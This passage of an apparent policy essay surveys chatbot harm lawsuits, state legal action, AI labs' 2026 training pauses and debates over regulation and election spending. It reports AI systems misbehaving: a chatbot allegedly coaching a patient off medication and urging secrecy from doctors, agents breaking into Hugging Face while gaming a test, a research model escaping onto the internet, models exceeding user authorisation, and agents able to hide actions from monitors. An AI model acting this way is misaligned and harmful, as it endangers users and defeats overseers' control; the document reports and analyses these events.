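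OpenAI said in October 2025 that about half a million users a week showed signs of psychosis in their conversations. That figure is an estimate of how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, not how many it harmed. JCOTS found little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause such harm across the population, though evidence of a correlation is growing. It lists features that worry researchers, such as flattering agreement with whatever the user says and tactics that prolong a conversation. It also cites a *New York Times* count of more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots. These cases are good reasons to investigate, but we can't use them to estimate how often chatbots make people worse or how often they help.

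The dispute over medical advice raises the narrower question of whether OpenAI could have set firmer limits. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users can't override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice is less binding. This is a good argument that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule. A firm rule on medicine would be harder to write, though, because the same model answers many harmless health questions. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Wan had used GPT-4o, a model it has since discontinued.

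The table puts the main events in order.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The press reports a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide involving Character.AI. | Harm, legal pressure |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies. | Harm |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI. | Legal pressure |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces an "adult mode" that will allow erotic conversations. | New product |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI adds optional parental controls. | Response |
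| By January 2026 | An OpenAI executive tells colleagues that protections for children are too weak. | Warning |
| January 2026 | OpenAI introduces software that estimates users' ages and restricts those it judges to be under 18. | Response |
| February 2026 | Wan dies. The next day OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its consumer app. | Harm, product withdrawal |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves adult mode. | Response |
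| April 2026 | Mathias Habib, aged 15, dies in Lebanon. | Harm |
| By the end of July 2026 | Sixteen states have passed laws on chatbots. | Binding rules |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens. | Response |
| October 2026 | Common Sense Media, a child safety group, reports that the teen version's protections fail. | Warning |
| October 2026 | Nine states and Habib's parents sue OpenAI. | Legal pressure |
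| November 2026 | Oregon sues over harm to young people. | Legal pressure |

OpenAI introduced all its main safeguards for teenagers after the first lawsuit against it, and released the separate teen version a year after that lawsuit. This order doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the changes, since OpenAI may already have been working on some of them. Either way, ChatGPT was in very wide use before these protections existed.

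Habib's death is a more direct test of the safeguards, because he died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age estimates. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that ChatGPT knew he was 15, that he asked it about ending his life, and that nobody warned them in the 23 days before he died. The parental controls were optional, however, and may not have been switched on for him. If they weren't, his death doesn't show that the controls failed, but it is evidence against relying on families to set up such protections.

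### The states go to court

OpenAI began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026 and planned to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk and said it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. OpenAI replied that some of the group's tests might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. An independent group could check whether the failures persist by repeating the tests on accounts with every control switched on.

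Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each filed in a separate state court and accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to serious risks, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, so they can argue about what OpenAI told its customers as well as what caused a particular death. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in these complaints may predate the teen version of ChatGPT.

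Texas followed on 23 October. It wants a court to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT, require an independent evaluator to approve any new model before OpenAI releases it there, and hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for misleading statements (IBTimes UK, *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*). Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, although its attorney general said no specific incident in the state had prompted the case. The complaint alleges that the teen version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders (KLCC, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). California had sued the day before, but over the Hugging Face attack. None of these claims has gone to trial yet.

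OpenAI answered the states by listing its safeguards and calling for rules "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company". DuPont had also wanted limits that applied to its competitors. The request is fair because teenagers can switch to another chatbot, but a company can also use it to delay changing its own product.

### What the social media trial decided

OpenAI's lawyers have probably studied the cases against social media companies, which faced similar claims first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It was the first such case to go to trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

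The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and they point to the safety tools they have built. The denial is mostly about intent, but negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so a jury could believe the denial and still find against them. The safety tools are better evidence of care, but only if they work and were introduced in time.

Proving that a platform caused harm is also difficult. One later plaintiff, an 18-year-old known as K.D.B., said she had used YouTube from age three and other platforms from about nine. She blamed features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for her compulsive use. With so many years and products involved, it's hard to say how much any one company contributed to her problems. Cigarette makers exploited a similar difficulty, but by 1953 researchers could already compare smokers with people who had never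 smoked. Few teenagers today have never used social media, and those few probably differ from the rest in other ways.

Meta and YouTube asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn it (*Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, Law360), and Meta appealed in July. The next two teenagers' cases were settled or withdrawn. In August Meta settled with nearly every state. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the amount as $17.1 billion, while press reports give it as up to $18 billion. Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. By the end of October it had also settled with K.D.B., leaving Snap, the maker of Snapchat, as the only defendant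 in her case.

Legal pressure led Meta to change its products before scientists had agreed on the size of the harm. But these settlements don't show that Meta now accepts the evidence against it, because a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial. One jury's verdict also can't establish that social media harms young people in general.

JCOTS draws three lessons for chatbots from social media: voluntary commitments mostly failed, scientific evidence alone came too slowly, and a lack of public information delayed action. The third lesson seems the most useful, because companies hold the conversation records and test results that outsiders would need to measure the harm. Kehoe's laboratory had a similar advantage over critics of leaded petrol. JCOTS also admits that untested laws carry risks, which is a good reason to review them once they are in force.

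### The adult mode and the executive who opposed it

Altman announced the adult mode two months after the Raine family sued. He said OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The principle is reasonable, but it works only if OpenAI can tell adults from children.

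Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president whose team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode". She also thought the company's protections against child exploitation were too weak and that it couldn't keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the firing in February, and Landymore summarised the story in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

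Campaigners assumed that OpenAI was punishing her for the warning. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) argues this, and also criticises AI executives for spending millions to weaken AI laws. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders haven't seen the complaint against her or OpenAI's investigation of it, so they can't tell whether the warning was the reason. We know more about Gebru's dismissal because the emails from both sides became public.

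It is easier to judge whether Beiermeister was right about the feature. OpenAI planned to launch it in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the age-estimating software got about one user in ten wrong. Some of those errors would have been adults classed as children, so the share of children who would have gained access is unclear. Engineers also struggled to stop the models producing illegal sexual scenarios. OpenAI's advisers feared users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

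OpenAI gave milder reasons for delaying ChatGPT's adult mode. It first told reporters that other work mattered more to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. It later said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment. Some investors thought the feature offered little profit for the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation. The feature also had no users yet, so OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by withdrawing a popular product. The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

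### Users who object to the safeguards

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users, though it isn't clear how many people protested. The model had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, and some of them loved it. A Futurism headline described users as "crashing out" over the loss of a model that said "I love you".

The model may have encouraged unhealthy attachment in some users, and critics could see these protests as proof. But people also value a product that comforts them, and JCOTS cites a 2024 paper claiming that AI companions reduce loneliness. People who depend on a chatbot may suffer when it disappears, so even a sensible withdrawal can do harm if the company gives users little help with the change.

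Tom's Guide reported that some adults complained that ChatGPT's age estimates led it to treat them as teenagers. Like drivers with the seat-belt interlock, they had to put up with a restriction because other people took risks. But the interlock protected the drivers it annoyed, whereas an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager gets no benefit. A company can reduce these mistakes by asking for identity documents, though users then give up some privacy.

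Users are divided over limits on AI. Many of the people suing OpenAI are users or their families, and they want stricter limits. In a 2026 survey that JCOTS cites, 60 per cent of Americans favoured government regulation to stop AI outputs from causing harm. Drivers were also divided, but the ones who wrote to Congress were the angry ones.

### Executives who warn about jobs

In most of the historical cases, makers played down the harm their products might do, but some AI executives have publicised the harm theirs might do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*, notes that such statements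 may also help to justify the companies' high valuations. If a product is predicted to replace millions of workers, investors can infer that employers might pay a lot for it. The prediction may still be sincere, but a warning about jobs therefore does less damage to a company than a warning that its chatbot endangers children.

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for restraint in how people talk about AI, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. A week earlier a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home, and the police found a manifesto about human extinction. Lehane criticised both those he called "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure, and said the industry should do more to explain AI's benefits.

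His concern about violence was legitimate. He also had a commercial reason to want the conversation about AI to be more cheerful, since 26 per cent of American voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. Asking people to talk more carefully is much milder than what happened to Carson or Nader, but it could discourage honest forecasts if executives come to treat any alarming prediction as irresponsible.

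Lehane said that several extreme predictions hadn't come true, and the figures available that spring partly supported him. In a February study of 6,000 executives by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, about two-thirds used AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations. American employers added 178,000 jobs in March, and unemployment fell to 4.3 per cent. These figures count against claims that mass unemployment had already begun. They are much weaker evidence against Amodei's warning, because total employment can grow while entry-level office jobs disappear, and he was describing what AI could do later.

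## AI developers and warnings of catastrophe

Besides job losses, many people, including the heads of AI companies, warn of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Someone might use a model to build a biological weapon or to attack a country's computer networks. A model might also be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many who give these warnings worry most about misalignment combined with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Each generation might then build the next faster than people could check it.

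No such catastrophe has happened. The case for the warning rests on arguments, laboratory tests and some much smaller incidents.

### Who gives the warning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company announced a pause. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contained no specific requests, so they could sign it and continue training.

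In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that researchers would have learned little from studying the models of that time for longer, because those models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. This is a good objection to pausing for research, but he also says that slowing down now would give society more time for public debate, which a pause in 2023 would also have done.

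Some of the people issuing warnings work, or used to work, for AI developers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns in public without punishment. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits him with making safety concerns mainstream.

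The largest statement by staff, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

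In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without being asked. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, might take over huge numbers of computers across the internet.

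### Who agreed and who did not

Rival AI companies agreed to a surprising degree. The signatories of the July statement included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI also endorsed it as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Amodei's essay won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman also promised to copy Anthropic's main commitment, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Musk's support was more limited. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what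 they developed. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

Meta did not take one clear position. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, but in August PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company with OpenAI. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and that each company could decide for itself when to wait. According to ETV Bharat, he noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

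Agreeing with the essay also didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Governments were less receptive than the companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking the country to cooperate on safety.

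### What the companies held back

Several companies did more than sign statements. The table lists the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026.

| Date | Step | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model from general release. | The model's skill at hacking | Anthropic releases it in June. |
| July | OpenAI stops running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. | The Hugging Face break-in | Work resumes in stages under new controls. |
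| August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold. | The break-in, and tests of a new model, Astra | The large run restarts on 28 August. |
| August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules. | Its own tests of Astra | OpenAI begins a limited release on 3 September. |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cybersecurity tests and pauses its riskier training environments. | Break-ins by its own models during tests | The pause lasts several weeks. |
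| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. | A research model gets onto the internet | Training resumes on 1 October. |
| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. | Its own tests of the model | OpenAI gives up the October release. |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model. | No incident, according to Amodei | Training is due to begin in January 2027. |

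In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used its two-week pause to strengthen the barriers around this training and monitor more of it. OpenAI now continuously checks the internal activity of its most capable models while they train with tools. Staff are expected to stop the work if an alert suggests a serious breach and they can't rule it out within 30 minutes.

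OpenAI wrote that this restraint came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the monitored work. It didn't say how much money the delays cost, so outsiders can't compare that figure with its revenue. The pauses were short, and OpenAI was releasing Astra less than a month after it first announced the slowdown.

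OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its own tests. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if nobody plans to release it. The company therefore kept a promise it had made before the rule restricted its work. DuPont took fourteen years to act on its promise about CFCs, but OpenAI's rule was more specific and relied on the company's own tests.

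The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India dates this to 20 September, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2 September. The later date fits better because OpenAI announced the wider pause around 25 September. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, describes the new set-up, in which frontier models train offline.

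Outside reviewers have given only partial reassurance. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

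The GPT-6.1 Astra decision concerned a product almost ready for sale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised it to do. OpenAI lost an October release, which is a more visible commercial sacrifice than pausing research, but customers could still buy the earlier Astra.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described the halt to outside tests and the pause in its riskier training environments.

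### Warnings or events

Most of these steps followed an accident or a worrying test result. The open letter of March 2023 did not bring about the six-month pause it asked for, but the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to stop some of its work immediately. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so even that warning may have gained much of its support because of the event.

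The earlier warnings still helped the companies prepare their responses. OpenAI had a written rule for a Critical model before it had such a model. Anthropic had been publishing research on recursive self-improvement and asking for compulsory tests in June, a month before the break-in. By then it had also held Mythos back for four months. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

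Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down without being prompted by an accident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

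Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. But the blog also found the delay mentioned in the document that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the company probably did postpone something. Its existing business continued as usual, and it released two new models on 9 November.

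Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety research. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the new rule to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

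The arithmetic supports his complaint about the length. If six generations of models separate today's systems from dangerously capable ones, six waits of 14 days add only twelve weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would add about a year to eighteen months. Whether that is enough depends on what researchers could learn in that time, which nobody knows yet. Anthropic called its own period an experiment, and even a short period may show whether a company can separate safety research from research that makes models more capable.

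### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, the same month Anthropic began to hold back Mythos. As Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

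Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors continued. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what happens. The companies' staff used similar reasoning in July when they asked for government help with a slowdown that would cover everyone.

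But a significant lead is rare. In November, Amodei wrote that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The new condition therefore lets Anthropic keep going in a close race when safeguards have fallen behind, which is the situation where the old promise would have mattered most. Companies may also be more willing to sign a promise to stop when they expect never to have to keep it.

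The November delay complicates Kaplan's argument, though it doesn't contradict the February change. Anthropic slowed down on its own and evidently thought the benefits were worth giving up part of its lead. But it chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong, and asks whether he would still oppose a pause that included every country.

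### Compulsory rules

Companies were much more divided over laws than over statements. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

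Wiener then introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. This could spare a company duplicate reporting, but it would also let the company choose the rules that suit it.

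Requiring a company to publish a plan does not ensure that the plan is good. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own scaling policy alongside it. Anthropic supports the law and may have had sensible legal reasons for separating its legal filing from its real policy, but a reluctant company could do the same and put much less effort into its real policy.

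New York's RAISE Act, by state legislator Alex Bores, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

The companies' allies have tried to stop states from making such rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed this, saying the technology would change too much in that time, and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban. The argument has since moved to preemption, a federal law that would override state ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) found that blocking state rules was a main aim of the industry's political committees in July 2026.

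By then Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Both companies therefore accept binding federal law in principle. This is a large change from OpenAI's position on SB 1047, though OpenAI had always preferred federal rules to Californian ones.

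Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for such a law:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test and audit models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit, such as the 60 to 90 day wait, would prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement.
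- Companies and government would pace the development of frontier models as a whole.

He also said states should remain free to go further in most areas, and obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. These points make the proposal more credible, because a company that only wanted a convenient federal law would ask for the opposite. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different idea, which was to set flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

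The White House has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not enforceable in court, so Meta could sign it without accepting a slowdown, and Anthropic could sign it while asking Congress for stronger measures.

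Even the promise to admit outside evaluators has been hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that they haven't been given the full access an employee has, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. Banks would be just as reluctant to open up to inspectors, but they usually can't refuse. This is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a law.

The same administration that rejected binding rules still interfered directly with products. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Companies that oppose legislation may therefore still be forced to suspend or delay products, and without published rules they can't easily predict when.

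### Start-ups and open-model developers

Thousands of companies build products on models trained by others. They are users in the same sense as Carson's farmers, and many of them opposed the rules. In 2024 start-ups and their investors campaigned against SB 1047. Their strongest objection concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so start-ups feared that companies would stop releasing open-weight models. Legislators narrowed the requirement to models under the developer's control, but many critics still worried about liability for what strangers did with a model.

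The dispute returned in the summer of 2026, when companies signed a letter defending open-weight models as part of the tradition of open-source software. Anthropic didn't sign. According to Willison (2026), it said three days later that it had never advocated a ban on such models. It also warned about their misuse and asked for action against rivals that train models on the outputs of other companies' systems. Both sides have a point about safety, because independent researchers can study an open-weight model more freely, but its developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous.

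Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's proposed speed limit in November. He argued that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to keep everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

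The second complaint deserves an answer, since a regulator that can block any model has great power over the economy. His first complaint is weaker as a description of the existing laws. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, though Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the exemption spares them the burden. They may depend on a larger supplier that passes on its costs. A speed limit on frontier models would affect most start-ups mainly by making them wait longer for a better model to build on. The delay would hurt them, but their competitors would face it too.

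### How OpenAI treated its critics

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which might be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

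A threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. Former employees are among the few people who know how a company treats risks in private, and nobody knows how many kept quiet. OpenAI's terms became public much sooner than the tobacco companies' documents, which came out only through lawsuits decades later, because a few people were willing to risk losing the money.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several advocacy groups that had criticised it. It was defending a lawsuit brought by Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding them. One of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief on Musk's side, so a question about its funding was reasonable. But Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, wrote that October that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode supported. Those seem to have little to do with Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, a senior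 OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great".

General Motors had also claimed a legal reason to investigate Nader, though its detectives asked about many other things. OpenAI's method was milder, because the target of a subpoena knows who sent it and can ask a judge to limit it, whereas Nader didn't know at first who was following him. But a small group must still pay lawyers to respond, and it may hesitate to criticise the company again.

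### The 2026 elections

Both sides then spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees started in August 2025, campaigned for light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists Brockman and his wife and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its biggest donors. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. The argument about catastrophic risk had partly become a contest between people connected with two rival companies.

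| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed in competitive races lost. The biggest loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees had spent $4.8 million on her campaign.

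Leading the Future's most prominent target, Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him. More AI money therefore supported him than opposed him, and the industry's spending may not have decided the race. Bores said the spending had at least drawn attention to AI. Two other legislators who had written state AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats with Public First's help.

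We can't treat the election results as a vote on catastrophic risk. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, and some Republicans backed by Public First lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how several Democrats campaigned against data centres, which voters often dislike for reasons unrelated to human extinction. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but the question didn't separate job losses from loss of control over AI.

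Both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. Sledge (2026), who tracked their spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change to a backlash from both parties against the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

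Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to the network in September, the same month Altman publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times* for this, gives no reason for the withdrawal. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

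## Which conditions went with resistance, delay or reform

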